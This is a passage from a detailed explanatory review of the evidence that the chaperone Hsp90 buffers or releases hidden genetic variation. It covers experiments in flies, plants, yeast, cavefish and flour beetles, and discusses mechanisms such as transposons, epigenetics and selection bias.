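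However, one set of crosses in the same study does show a genetic effect that depends on Hsp90. All 54 flies with one defective copy of the *Pdf* gene kept a rhythm in constant darkness, as did all 51 flies with one severely defective copy of *Hsp83*. Of 43 flies with one defective copy of each, only 33 did. The *Pdf* mutation therefore affected whether flies were rhythmic only when Hsp90 was low. This is a clear example of what a capacitor is supposed to do, but it involves a single mutation that the experimenters chose because they already suspected a connection. One could equally say that a full supply of PDF hides the *Hsp83* mutation.

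### Plants and yeast

The small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* usually fertilizes itself, so the plants of a laboratory strain are nearly identical genetically. Differences among seedlings of one strain are therefore probably accidents of development, but if seedlings of two strains grow in the same dish with the same drug and consistently differ, the cause is very probably genetic.

In 2002, Christine Queitsch, Todd Sangster and Lindquist grew *Arabidopsis* seedlings with low doses of Hsp90 inhibitors. As in flies, the seedlings developed various abnormal shapes, which depended on the strain. Sangster, Bahrami and colleagues (2007), in *Phenotypic Diversity and Altered Environmental Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana*, followed this with plants that had reduced levels of Hsp90, which makes it less likely that side effects of the drugs caused the diversity. But Coculla and colleagues point out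 that loss of Hsp90 increases variation even among genetically identical flies and *Arabidopsis* plants. Some of the increase therefore isn't cryptic genetic variation, and counting all of it as such would overstate how much genetic variation Hsp90 had masked.

Genetic mapping can identify the inherited part. Researchers cross two strains and let the descendants fertilize themselves for several generations, which produces many inbred lines with different mixtures of the parents' chromosomes. They then measure a trait in every line, with and without a shortage of Hsp90. If lines with strain A's version of a stretch of chromosome have longer stems than lines with strain B's version, but only when Hsp90 is low, that stretch must contain a difference whose effect Hsp90 normally hides. Lindquist's group published mapping work of this kind in 2008, lowering Hsp90 with both drugs and RNA interference,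 which silences a chosen gene. Because the differences come from the parent strains, mapping also shows that the variation existed before Hsp90 was lowered.

Researchers can measure a trait's usefulness more directly in yeast, because a strain's growth rate in a given condition is a large part of its fitness there. Daniel Jarosz and Lindquist (2010) compared how yeasts from diverse habitats grew when Hsp90 worked normally and when it was inhibited. They found that traits dependent on Hsp90 were common and frequently adaptive. Most of these traits came from existing variation in protein-coding DNA and in the regulatory DNA that controls when genes are active. High temperature, which many yeasts encounter in nature, changed growth in ways similar to inhibiting Hsp90.

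Jarosz and Lindquist also found that a strain's genotype correlated more closely with its growth when Hsp90 was inhibited. Random damage would have weakened this correlation. Still, a growth trait that depends on Hsp90 can either appear or disappear when Hsp90 is low, so the number of such traits isn't the number of variants that Hsp90 hides. Hung, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Hsp90-dependent gene expression is strain-specific and common among yeast strains*, found that inhibiting Hsp90 changed the activity of many genes by different amounts in five strains, so its effect on gene expression also depended on genetic background.

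The yeast work revealed less about how traits persist. In *Heat shock protein drives yeast evolution* (2010), a Whitehead Institute press release, Lindquist said she still wanted to learn how a trait that relies on Hsp90 becomes heritable without stress.

### Fish

By this time critics were asking for an animal in which released variation had plausibly helped in nature. According to National Geographic, Lindquist asked the developmental biologist Clifford Tabin for a candidate, and he suggested blind cavefish. The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, lives in rivers, but several groups colonized dark caves and evolved to be blind. Variants in at least 14 regions of the genome influence their eye loss.

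Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution*, raised the young of sighted river fish with the Hsp90 inhibitor radicicol. As adults, these fish varied more in eye size than untreated ones, with a standard deviation 83 percent higher. Some eyes were larger and others smaller than any in untreated broods. Radicicol did not change the eyes of an inbred strain of zebrafish, so it doesn't simply disrupt eye development in every fish.

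The team then mated treated fish whose eyes were smaller than those of any untreated fish in the experiment. Their offspring grew up without the drug, and all had eyes at the lower end of the range, many of them smaller than those of any untreated river fish. Small eyes were therefore heritable and no longer needed the drug. But the comparison was with unselected fish, and breeding from the smallest-eyed untreated fish might also have reduced eye size, if more slowly, as selection without heat did in the fly experiments of Sabarís and colleagues.

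To connect this to caves, Rohner and colleagues looked for a natural stress. Cave water contains less dissolved salt than river water, so it conducts electricity less well. Conductivity was 230 microsiemens in one cave and 1,300 in nearby rivers. River fish raised in water as dilute as cave water varied more in eye size, with a standard deviation 50 percent higher than usual. They also switched on the same stress-response genes as fish treated with radicicol, and made more Hsp90. This suggests that dilute water overtaxes the Hsp90 system, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured how much Hsp90 was available to its client proteins. Dilute water could also affect eyes in other ways.

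Present-day cavefish have no visible eyes, so the team measured their eye sockets. Radicicol made the sockets smaller on average but not more variable. Rohner and colleagues infer that evolution in caves had already sorted the alleles that respond to Hsp90, leaving those that reduce eye size. This would be expected if released variation contributed to eye loss, but selection could also have sorted the same alleles after the fish became blind for other reasons. Identifying the responsible genes would help to settle this, but Tabin's group was still searching for them in 2022, according to *Tenth International Symposium on the Hsp90 chaperone machine*.

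Work on zebrafish has revealed a harmful eye defect and differences in cold tolerance, a trait that might be useful to wild fish. *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* reports that radicicol revealed small or missing eyes in the offspring of 7 out of 24 mated pairs from one mutant stock, but never in three other mutant stocks. The defect was independent of the mutation the stock was kept for. *Inhibition of Embryonic HSP 90 Function Promotes Variation of Cold Tolerance* reports that zebrafish varied more in how long they survived cold if they had spent their first two days after fertilization in radicicol or in almost pure water. The offspring of the most tolerant fish also survived longer than the control group.

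### Flour beetles

None of these animal studies had both identified the gene behind a released trait and shown that the trait could be advantageous. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Rascha Sayed, Joachim Kurtz and colleagues attempted both with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. Their stock, Cro1, came from beetles caught in Croatia in 2010, and they had kept it in large, genetically varied populations.

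They injected male pupae with RNA that silences *Hsp83* and mated the resulting adults with untreated females. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, but this trait was not heritable. The team paired these offspring with one another, and in the next generation 32 of 757 adults had small eyes, which nobody had seen in the stock before. Affected beetles had about a quarter of the usual number of ommatidia, the units of an insect's compound eye. The team then repeated the work with larvae fed the inhibitor 17-DMAG.

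| How the team lowered Hsp90 | Generation with small eyes | Affected beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Gene silencing in males | Grandchildren | 32 of 757 (4.2%) |
| 17-DMAG, low dose | Children | 1 of 226 (0.4%) |
| 17-DMAG, high dose | Children | 39 of 764 (5.1%) |
| 17-DMAG, first repeat | Grandchildren | 12 of 1,905 (0.6%) |
| 17-DMAG, second repeat | Grandchildren | 7 of 712 (1.0%) |

The trait persisted without further treatment. Pairs of small-eyed beetles had small-eyed offspring, and the team established lines in which nearly every beetle had small eyes, although *Hsp83* was as active as in the original stock. When they crossed a line from the silencing experiment with one from the drug experiment, all the offspring had small eyes, so the same gene was responsible in both. The small-eye allele was recessive, so a beetle normally needs two copies to show the trait.

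After about 50 generations, the team compared the DNA of small-eyed and normal-eyed beetles from both sources. The differences pointed to the same short region of one chromosome, which contains *atonal*, a gene that insects need to form light-sensing cells. Silencing *atonal* in normal larvae produced the same small eyes in 41 to 74 percent of adults, depending on the experiment, and *atonal* was less active than usual in the small-eyed lines. The team found no change in the Atonal protein that could explain the trait, so they suspect an unidentified variant in nearby regulatory DNA. Silencing *Hsp83* in larvae reduced *atonal* activity by about 70 percent, which makes a link between Hsp90 and the eye plausible.

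To test whether small eyes could be useful, the team bred small-eyed and normal-eyed siblings and kept pairs of each under constant light or a normal cycle of light and dark. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs had a clear advantage, averaging 24.3 offspring to the normal-eyed pairs' 18.3. Under the normal cycle, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, a difference that chance easily explains. But the siblings tended to differ in the genes close to *atonal*, which are inherited along with it, so a neighbouring gene could be responsible for the advantage. The team also gave the beetles too little flour to burrow out of the light, as beetles in a flour store could.

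#### Was it Hsp90 or inbreeding?

A simpler explanation could account for much of this. One of the original beetles may have carried a single copy of an old recessive allele for small eyes. Half of its offspring would then inherit the allele and look normal. If two of these carriers mated, a quarter of their offspring would have small eyes, whether or not Hsp90 had been lowered. In the silencing experiment, the 32 affected beetles all came from 2 of 15 families, in which 25.5 and 29.4 percent of beetles had small eyes, both close to a quarter.

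The allele could easily have escaped notice before. The team set up 20 to 30 pairs for each kind of cross, so a single copy among 50 beetles would be a frequency of 1 percent, and only about one beetle in 10,000 in a randomly mating stock would then have two copies. Sayed and colleagues say that an allele already present in the stock could explain why the trait kept recurring, and that transposons are unlikely to have inserted in the same place repeatedly. They disagree with the simple explanation about whether Hsp90 had been hiding the allele.

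The controls don't rule out inbreeding. The team injected some beetles with RNA matching a bacterial gene and fed others flour without the drug, which controls for effects of the injection and the food. But beetles in the same family share the same degree of inbreeding, so the relevant count is 2 affected families out of 15, rather than 32 affected beetles out of 757. If 2 in 15 were the normal rate without treatment, a control group of 15 families would have no affected families about 12 percent of the time. Ruling out inbreeding would take many untreated families, with mates as closely related as those in the treated families.

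The first drug experiment is harder to explain this way, because small eyes appeared among the children of treated beetles. Both parents of an affected beetle would have to carry the allele, and the team had picked the larvae at random from the stock. Families averaged about 49 offspring, so 39 affected beetles is roughly a quarter of three families. If the allele were rare, three pairs of carriers would be unlikely unless many of the larvae were related. The treatment may therefore have contributed. In the two repeats, however, small eyes appeared only among the grandchildren, in at most 1 percent of them.

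In one generation of one small-eyed line, 822 of 825 beetles had small eyes despite normal *Hsp83* activity. If two copies of the allele produce small eyes when Hsp90 is normal, Hsp90 can't have been doing much to hide them, and the allele's rarity would be enough to explain why nobody had seen the trait. In flies, selection had many generations to assemble alleles that produce deformed eyes without an Hsp90 shortage, but that can't explain a trait that depends on one gene.

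Sayed and colleagues answer that the treatment caused an epigenetic change that outlasted it. Their best evidence is that when small-eyed beetles ate drugs that alter the chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around, some of their offspring, up to a third in one group, had normal eyes. Also, in crosses where simple inheritance would give a quarter of the offspring small eyes, 25.4 percent had them under constant light but only 19.4 percent under the normal cycle. So light conditions can hide the trait in some beetles with two copies, but this doesn't show that Hsp90 hides it in the original stock.

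A direct test would use DNA markers near *atonal* to find beetles with two copies of the allele in the untreated stock. If their eyes are normal until Hsp90 falls, the capacitor explanation is right. If their eyes are already small, inbreeding probably explains most of the effect. For now, the study is good evidence that a variant near *atonal* reduces the eyes and that small eyes can be an advantage under constant light. It's much weaker evidence that Hsp90 had been masking the variant's effect.

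### Are released traits useful?

The most common objection to Hsp90 as an aid to evolution is that nearly all the traits released by lowering it are harmful. Rohner and colleagues saw many other abnormalities in their treated fish, most of which either disappeared or killed the fish. Lindquist herself said, in a press release that Newswise carried in 2008, that most of the traits released in earlier work would have been detrimental. A shortage of Hsp90 is also harmful in itself, as the rapid loss of the *Hsp83* mutation from the fly lines shows. In nature, a useful trait would have to make up for that harm as well.

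Rutherford and colleagues reply that a trait can look monstrous without greatly reducing fitness. They compared lines of flies that had been selected for about 40 generations for high or low rates of deformed eyes. The deformity was 120 times as common in some lines as in others, but they found no difference in egg hatching, survival to adulthood or the number of eggs females laid over their lives. They also found no loss of fitness in competition experiments with tens of thousands of flies, which were sensitive enough to detect the loss caused by a mutation that turns the eyes white. They conclude that Hsp90 can release a change in one body part without damaging the rest of the animal, and that such a change might be useful in some unusual environment.

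This refutes the claim that released traits are always harmful, at least in the laboratory. But 40 generations gave natural selection plenty of time to remove harmful alleles that had accompanied the deformity, so the first deformed flies may have been much less healthy. Even if a trait does no detectable harm, it must bring a benefit to be an adaptation, and Sayed and colleagues note that deformed eyes brought none in any environment where researchers tested them.

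Evidence from wild flies is also discouraging. Because strong mutations and drugs may be poor guides to what happens in nature, *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation* (2012) searched more than 4,500 flies from 42 populations around the world for natural mutations in *Hsp83* and studied their effects. It concluded that the variation Hsp90 hides is harmful.

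Yeast is the strongest counterexample, because Jarosz and Lindquist measured growth in many strains and didn't have to guess which traits might help. But yeast may also be a favourable case, because a population can lose most of its cells and regrow from a few survivors within days. It can therefore survive the release of many harmful traits if a rare one is useful. Populations of fish or beetles are smaller and recover more slowly.

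The cavefish case depends on what advantage, if any, small eyes give. Eyes use energy and are no use in the dark, so losing them could well be an advantage. *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae* tested whether small eyes also help young fish find food in the dark. Hybrid larvae from crosses between river fish and cavefish competed for scarce food for ten days, either in light or in darkness, and only about 15 percent survived. The survivors' eyes averaged 0.230 mm in the dark and 0.219 mm in the light. This difference was not significant, and it was the opposite of what would be expected if small eyes helped in the dark. Small eyes might still be an advantage later in life or over many generations.

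Released traits need to be useful only occasionally, as in Masel's comparison with dormant seeds, so critics and defenders can both be right about the typical trait. Whether the release benefits a population depends on how often a useful trait appears and whether the population can withstand the harm from the others. We can't estimate that frequency from the animal studies, because researchers pursued the few traits that looked promising or were easy to breed. In cavefish, for example, they deliberately chose eye size, a trait that had probably been useful.

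### Hidden variants and mutations in general

Mapping in plants and yeast and selection experiments in flies and fish provide strong evidence that populations contain old heritable differences whose effects depend on Hsp90. But selection had already filtered these differences while Hsp90 was working normally. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues confirm that Hsp90 tends to reduce the effects of variation in natural yeast populations, a result that their "robustness" and "selection" hypotheses both predict. Separating the two hypotheses requires mutations that selection has hardly touched, rather than more species or wild strains. Such mutations can be found in mutation accumulation lines, which researchers breed through tiny bottlenecks so that even harmful mutations can survive.

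## How Hsp90 changes traits inside the cell

A shortage of Hsp90 can change a trait by exposing genetic differences that already existed. Hsp90 may stop supporting a mutated protein, or a signal may become so weak that small differences elsewhere in the genome begin to affect the trait. The shortage can also change which genes are active, and a severe shortage can let transposons cause new mutations. Traits that come from new mutations or inherited changes in gene activity were not stored in the population as genetic variation.

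### Mutated proteins that need more help

In the simplest route, a mutated protein keeps its shape only while Hsp90 supports it. Some of the best evidence comes from human disease. *HSP90 Shapes the Consequences of Human Genetic Variation* (2017) examined how strongly more than 1,500 disease-causing mutant proteins bind Hsp90 and another chaperone, Hsp70. Mutants that bound mainly to Hsp90 tended to cause milder disease.

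The researchers then studied Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease in which cells are bad at repairing certain kinds of DNA damage. Many patients have mutations in the gene *FANCA*. The mutant proteins that bound mostly to Hsp70 hardly worked, while those that bound mostly to Hsp90 still partly worked. When the researchers inhibited Hsp90 or warmed cells to fever temperatures, the proteins that bound mostly to Hsp90 became unstable. The cells also became more sensitive to the DNA-damaging chemicals that are especially harmful to people with the disease.

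In a pair of identical twins, a second mutation in *FANCA* had arisen in their body cells and protected them from anaemia. The protein with both mutations bound less Hsp90 than the protein with only the first, as expected if the second mutation made the protein stable enough to depend less on Hsp90.

This strongly supports the claim that Hsp90 can reduce the effects of an existing mutation. But the *FANCA* mutations were never fully hidden, since they cause disease even when Hsp90 works normally. The study also began with mutations found in patients, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all mutations Hsp90 makes milder.

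### Signals close to a threshold

A hidden variant can also be in a protein that doesn't need Hsp90. Suppose an eye develops normally if the cells that build it receive a signal of at least 50 units. Two flies each produce a signal of 100 units, but they have different versions of a protein further down the pathway. The first fly's version passes on 90 percent of the signal and the second's passes on 70 percent, so both flies have normal eyes. If a shortage of Hsp90 cuts the original signal to 60 units, 54 units reach the cells in the first fly and 42 in the second. Only the second fly develops an abnormal eye, even though its version of the protein is as stable as before.

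Hsp90 affects signals of this kind. *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* describes how geneticists searched for mutations that counteract the effects of mutations in Sevenless and Raf, two signalling proteins in the developing fly eye. They found mutations in *Hsp83*, and the varied abnormalities among the progeny of these mutants helped prompt the capacitor hypothesis.

A weakened signal reveals old variants, so this route also supports the claim that the variation existed beforehand. It gives less support to the idea that Hsp90 has a special role in protecting development, because anything else that cut the signal from 100 to 60 units would reveal the same difference between the two flies. Hsp90 would stand out only because it supports so many pathways and runs short under stress.

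Siegal and Masel ask whether Hsp90 would stand out if researchers depleted the product of every other gene in the same way. They point to a search for yeast genes whose loss makes cell shape more sensitive to environmental noise. The search found unusually many genes that affect the organization of chromosomes, but not unusually many genes for chaperones. Because it measured resistance to environmental noise, it doesn't settle how Hsp90 compares with other genes in hiding genetic differences.

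Either a weakened signal or a misfolded mutant protein could explain a rise in variation, or even a successful selection experiment. To distinguish them, researchers have to identify the responsible variant and check whether its protein depends on Hsp90.

### Changes in gene regulation

Jarosz and Lindquist traced some of the Hsp90-dependent traits in yeast to regulatory DNA. The transcription factors that bind to this DNA may well need Hsp90, even though the DNA itself doesn't encode a protein that could need a chaperone. Suppose one yeast strain has a strong binding site for a transcription factor and another has a weak one. With plenty of the factor, both sites switch their gene on. When Hsp90 runs short and less of the factor is active, only the strong site still works. The suspected variant near *atonal* in flour beetles could act in a similar way.

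#### Old viruses in the mouse genome

Hsp90 also helps control endogenous retroviruses, which are the remains of viruses that inserted their DNA into the genomes of an animal's ancestors. Viral DNA can switch on neighbouring genes, so cells normally keep it silent. In 2017, researchers treated three kinds of mouse cell with an Hsp90 inhibitor and found that many of these retroviruses became active. Genes within about 25,000 DNA letters of the affected retroviruses also became more active. The team traced much of this to a protein called KAP1, which needs Hsp90 to stay attached to the viral DNA and keep it silent.

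Two further experiments tested whether the viral DNA was responsible. In the first, the team deleted one piece of viral DNA near the gene *C1s1*. The inhibitor still activated similar viral sequences elsewhere in the genome but no longer activated *C1s1*.

The second experiment used hybrid cells, which had one set of chromosomes from each of two mouse strains. Retroviruses had inserted their DNA in different places in the two strains. For example, only one strain had viral DNA inside the gene *Arsk*. The inhibitor made that strain's copy of *Arsk* about three times as active and had little effect on the other copy. Both copies shared the same cells, proteins and dose of the drug, so the difference must come from the DNA in or near the gene. The same pattern held on average for 7 genes in embryonic stem cells and 16 in the precursors of nerve cells.

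This is unusually clear evidence that Hsp90 can hide an existing genetic difference. The viral DNA was already in the sequenced genomes of the two strains, so new mutations can't explain the result. Fever temperatures, arsenic and oxidative stress activated the same types of retrovirus in stem cells, which connects the effect to conditions an animal might encounter. But the experiment measured gene activity in cultured cells, so it didn't show that any mouse would look or behave differently, or that the change would be useful. The system it studied silences viral DNA and may not protect against other kinds of mutation.

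#### Traits in nearly identical flies

Chromatin, which is DNA and the proteins it winds around, can be in states that make genes easier or harder to switch on. Cells can pass these states on when they divide, and animals occasionally pass them on to their offspring. A trait caused by an inherited chromatin state could respond to selection even if the animals with the trait were genetically the same as those without it.

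A 2003 experiment used almost genetically identical flies with a mutation that switches on a gene called *Krüppel* in a part of the developing eye where it should be off. The mutation rarely has a visible effect by itself, but it predisposes flies to grow extra tissue from the eye. Lowering Hsp90 made these outgrowths more common, and they persisted in later generations whose Hsp90 was normal. Mutations in nine genes of the trithorax group, which help keep active genes active, also produced the outgrowths. *Hsp90 Affecting Chromatin Remodeling Might Explain Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance in Drosophila* interprets these results as epigenetic inheritance of a changed state of the *Krüppel* gene.

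If this interpretation is right, the shortage of Hsp90 created the heritable difference, which weakens the claim that released variation existed beforehand. But "almost identical" leaves room for some genetic variation, and the supposedly inbred line D907 had enough to respond to selection for extra wing veins. *Hsp90 and chromatin* also points out that the outgrowths depend on the *Krüppel* mutation, so their origin isn't purely epigenetic.

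According to the same commentary, the traits Rutherford and Lindquist studied in detail were certainly genetic, because they disappeared when affected flies mated with unrelated ones and the offspring had normal Hsp90, whereas an epigenetic trait would have persisted. The disappearance is weaker evidence against an epigenetic cause than this suggests. Gangaraju, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Drosophila Piwi Functions in Hsp90-Mediated Suppression of Phenotypic Variation*, studied the same eye outgrowths and attributed them partly to epigenetic changes. When they mated affected males with females of an ordinary strain, the outgrowths disappeared in the offspring and came back a generation later. A trait that needs two copies of a predisposing allele can behave like this whether or not chromatin is also involved.

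Their own evidence for epigenetic inheritance has a similar weakness. After the cross they selected for outgrowths, and the proportion of affected flies rose in each generation. But crossing two strains mixes their genes, so selection among genetic differences could have produced at least some of that rise. A convincing case would require selecting among flies whose genomes had been sequenced and contained no relevant differences. The better evidence that the deformed eyes in Rutherford and Lindquist's flies were genetic is that several separate genetic differences contributed to them.

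### New mutations from transposons

Valeria Specchia and colleagues raised a more direct challenge in 2010. Flies suppress transposons in their reproductive cells with short RNAs called piRNAs, which guide proteins such as Piwi to the transposons' RNA. Specchia's team found that flies with defective *Hsp83* made fewer piRNAs and had more active transposons. In flies with two defective copies, several transposons had moved to new places in the genome.

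The team also looked at 3,220 mutant flies and found visible abnormalities in 30, about 1 percent. One of the 30 lacked bristles on its head and thorax, like flies with a known mutation in the gene *noc*. Its *noc* gene contained a transposon, so the abnormality came from a new mutation. On this view, Hsp90 suppresses mutation, and losing it makes a fly a mutator, an organism that mutates unusually often.

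Biologists disagree about how much of Hsp90's effect on traits comes from transposons. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila* concludes that the abnormalities in *Hsp83* mutants are more likely to come from new insertions than from old variants. Specchia's own group is more cautious. In *The “Special” crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster*, they attribute Hsp90's effect on body form to transposons "at least in part", and describe its role in silencing them as additional to its buffering role. *The Role of HSP90 in Preserving the Integrity of Genomes Against Transposons* takes the same position.

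The fly with the damaged *noc* gene is weaker evidence for the mutator hypothesis than the new insertions in flies with two defective copies of *Hsp83*. Piacentini, Fanti and colleagues (2014), who defend the hypothesis, report in *Transposons, environmental changes, and heritable induced phenotypic variability* that transposons cause more than 80 percent of the spontaneous mutations recovered from natural fly populations. A spontaneous mutation in a fly is therefore likely to come from a transposon even if the fly's Hsp90 works normally.

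A rise in transposon activity is also not the same as a rise in mutations. Cells first copy an active transposon into RNA, and only some of that RNA leads to a new insertion. Piacentini and colleagues acknowledge that stressed plants often accumulate a lot of transposon RNA but show only a moderate increase in insertions, and sometimes none.

Unstable chromosomes are another possible source of new mutations, besides transposons. Siegal and Masel discuss experiments in which inhibiting Hsp90 in yeast destabilized chromosomes, leaving cells with too many or too few. Some of these changes help yeast survive stress, and a cell that has lost one chromosome of a pair can recover by duplicating the other. A trait caused by such a change could therefore look like released variation that vanishes when Hsp90 returns to normal. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* lists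 several other kinds of genetic damage that inhibiting Hsp90 can cause.

One reply, also in that review, is that drugs and mild heat produce the same traits consistently, whereas new mutations should produce different traits each time. Consistency alone doesn't show that the traits come from existing genetic variation, because a drug could also disturb development directly in the same way in every animal. Stronger evidence is a trait that keeps appearing in one strain but not in others, as the typical defects of different fly strains do. Random insertions don't explain that pattern well, or the mapped traits in *Arabidopsis* and yeast.

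### How much Hsp90 does a fly have to lose?

Siegal and Masel also argue against the mutator hypothesis on the grounds that it takes a much larger loss of Hsp90 to mobilize transposons than to reveal existing variants. Rutherford and Lindquist's flies had one working copy of *Hsp83* and so roughly half the usual amount of Hsp90. If transposons stay silent at that level, new insertions can't explain the flies' abnormalities.

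The argument relies heavily on the work of Gangaraju and colleagues, who varied the number of working copies of *piwi*, the gene for Piwi. When mothers with one working copy mated with males that had the *Krüppel* mutation, about 7 percent of 146 offspring had eye outgrowths, compared with none of 122 when the *piwi* mutation came from the father. The team found no increase in transposon RNA in the ovaries of females with one working copy, and an earlier study had found that one copy is enough to prevent new transposon insertions. Halving the supply of Piwi therefore reveals the outgrowths without mobilizing transposons.

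That is a result about Piwi. Siegal and Masel apply it to Hsp90 "by extension", because Piwi and Hsp90 belong to the same protein complex and affect the same trait. Gangaraju and colleagues also did experiments in which they inhibited Hsp90 itself, and these are less reassuring:

| What the team changed | Eye outgrowths | Transposon RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers with one working copy of *piwi* | About 7% of offspring | No increase |
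| Geldanamycin, an Hsp90 inhibitor | Rose from 1.2% to 10.8% | Increased |

The drug that revealed the outgrowths also made transposons more active. Extra copies of *piwi* largely prevented the increase in transposon RNA. Piwi was chemically different from normal in flies with one defective copy of *Hsp83*, and more so in flies with two. Losing half the usual Hsp90 is therefore enough to affect Piwi, although this doesn't show that it is enough to mobilize transposons.

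The reply is still plausible. Specchia and colleagues found their new insertions in flies with two defective copies of *Hsp83*, which have lost more Hsp90 than Rutherford and Lindquist's flies. The flies given geldanamycin had more transposon RNA, but not necessarily more insertions. However, the claim that halving Hsp90 leaves transposons in place is inferred from *piwi*. The direct test would be to sequence many offspring of flies with one working copy of *Hsp83* and count the new insertions. The test would also have to include Hsp90 inhibitors, since researchers used them in much of the work on fish, plants and beetles.

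Siegal and Masel also cite a natural *Hsp83* variant that halves the gene's activity. Flies with this variant lose fitness faster than others when inbred, especially at higher temperatures. The experimenters had crossed the two kinds of fly several times before inbreeding them, so that their other genes, including any old transposon insertions, were evenly mixed. This makes it unlikely that the flies with low Hsp90 started with more harmful insertions, but it is weaker evidence against new insertions during the inbreeding.

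Even a small contribution from transposons would matter for the idea that Hsp90 helps evolution by releasing variation temporarily, because a transposon that has landed in a gene usually stays there, along with any harm it causes. By contrast, a mutated client protein can regain its shape and a weak signal can regain its strength when Hsp90 recovers.

### When Hsp90 helps a mutation take effect

In all the routes described so far, a mutation has more effect when Hsp90 is scarce. Other mutations have an effect only when Hsp90 is present, and Hsp90 is called a potentiator of these mutations.

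The standard example is v-Src, a protein that causes cancer in chickens. It is a viral version of Src, a kinase that helps control cell growth. Mutations make v-Src permanently active, but also much more dependent on Hsp90 than Src is. Inhibiting Hsp90 makes v-Src unstable, and the cell loses the growth signal. *Hsp90 Orchestrates Stress Response Signaling Governing Fungal Drug Resistance* describes a wider pattern in cancer, in which Hsp90 allows tumours to develop by stabilizing mutant proteins that would otherwise misfold.

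Hsp90 helps the unstable *FANCA* mutants keep their useful original function, but here it keeps an unstable protein carrying out a harmful new activity.

Hsp90 can also help a mutation take effect by supporting proteins that have not mutated. In 2005, Leah Cowen and Lindquist studied how fungi become resistant to drugs. A resistance mutation alone may not save a cell, because the cell also needs to respond to the stress the drug causes. Calcineurin, one of the proteins that control this response, depends on Hsp90. With enough Hsp90, a fungus with a new resistance mutation can survive the drug immediately. Cowen and Lindquist found that Hsp90 inhibitors, and even fever temperatures, could remove the resistance.

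Potentiation is compatible with the claim that released variation is old, since a population can contain old variants that Hsp90 buffers and old variants that it potentiates. But potentiation is evidence against the claim that Hsp90 reduces the effects of mutations in general. Hsp90's mechanism doesn't determine which kind of variant should be more common, so researchers have to count them.

The fungal results also suggest a different way in which Hsp90 could help adaptation. As a capacitor, Hsp90 helps when it runs short, because the shortage exposes hidden variation. A new resistance mutation, however, is useful immediately because Hsp90 is plentiful, and a shortage would remove the benefit just when the cell was under stress. Cowen and Lindquist found that resistance in a fungus infecting a patient depended on Hsp90 at first but became less dependent on it over time. This resembles genetic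 assimilation, but the trait began with a new mutation whose effect Hsp90 exposed to selection.

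## Tests with mutations that selection has not filtered

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used the same methods to study natural yeast strains and yeast lines that differ only by new mutations, which selection has hardly touched. When a drug inhibits Hsp90, the natural strains tend to differ more in cell shape, while the lines with new mutations tend to differ slightly less. Together, these results are the best evidence that Hsp90 does not protect against mutations in general, at least for yeast cell shape. Some other proteins may do so, but the one researchers have studied most closely also helps certain new mutations take effect.

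### How selection can make Hsp90 look like a buffer

Stabilizing selection removes variants that visibly change a trait and leaves those whose effects are hidden. The made-up example of 100 fly mutations shows the resulting bias by counting mutations, but experimenters usually measure variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four lines of yeast carry one mutation each, and the best value of some trait is 0.

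| Line | Trait with Hsp90 | Trait without Hsp90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 |
| **Variance, all four lines** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Variance, A and D only** | 0 | 9 |

Hsp90 buffers the mutations in A and D and potentiates those in B and C. The variance among the four lines is 4.5 both with and without Hsp90, so Hsp90 has no net buffering effect. But if selection acts while Hsp90 is working normally, it eliminates B and C, which are far from the best value. The variance among the survivors is 0 with Hsp90 and 9 without it. A researcher who studied only A and D would conclude that Hsp90 is a powerful buffer, although the effect of each mutation is unchanged.

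If the population had instead evolved without Hsp90, selection would have kept B and C, and adding Hsp90 would also have raised the variance, from 0 to 9. Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, make this argument for any gene with two alleles. A population accumulates the mutations that its usual allele hides, and swapping in the other allele reveals some of them.

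They add that a change can reveal hidden variation even while making organisms more robust. If the values of A and D without Hsp90 were instead 2 and −2, losing Hsp90 would lower the variance among all four lines from 4.5 to 2, so the lines would be more robust to these mutations without it. The variance among the survivors of selection would still rise, from 0 to 4.

Hermisson and Wagner argued in 2004 that released variation is not evidence of lost robustness. To measure robustness, researchers need a sample of mutations that selection has not filtered.

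### Line crossing and line spreading

The example also illustrates two ways in which Hsp90 can interact with mutations. Both can be shown on a graph where a line for each yeast strain joins the trait's value with Hsp90, on the left, to its value without Hsp90, on the right. If the lines fan out towards the right, the strains have become more different, which geneticists call line spreading. Lines that converge also count as spreading. If the lines cross, so that the strains change rank, this is line crossing. Only spreading changes the amount of variation.

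The variance due to the interaction, $V_I$, is the sum of a spreading term and a crossing term:

$$V_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2 + \sigma_1\sigma_2(1 - r)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations among strains with and without Hsp90, and $r$ is the correlation between the strains' values in the two conditions. For all four lines in the example, the standard deviations are equal and $r$ is 0, so the spreading term is 0 and the crossing term is 4.5. After selection leaves only A and D, $\sigma_1$ is 0 and $\sigma_2$ is 3, so the spreading term is 4.5 and the crossing term is 0.

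### New mutations and Hsp90

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used 94 mutation accumulation lines of baker's yeast, all descended from one ancestor. The researchers who bred the lines had restarted each one from a randomly picked colony, whatever its size, 100 times over roughly 2,000 generations. The cells had two copies of each chromosome, which gave recessive mutations further protection from selection. By the end, the lines had an average of about four single-letter mutations per set of chromosomes, and a larger number of mutations in repetitive DNA. The single-letter mutations showed no sign of selection.

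The team used cells with only one set of chromosomes, so that no intact copy could mask a mutation. They grew each line with and without 8.5 μM geldanamycin, stained the cell walls and DNA, and measured the cells in photographs. They combined 132 measurements of shape into 29 composite traits. Inhibiting Hsp90 can make even genetically identical cells more varied, so the team estimated the variation within each line separately from the differences between lines.

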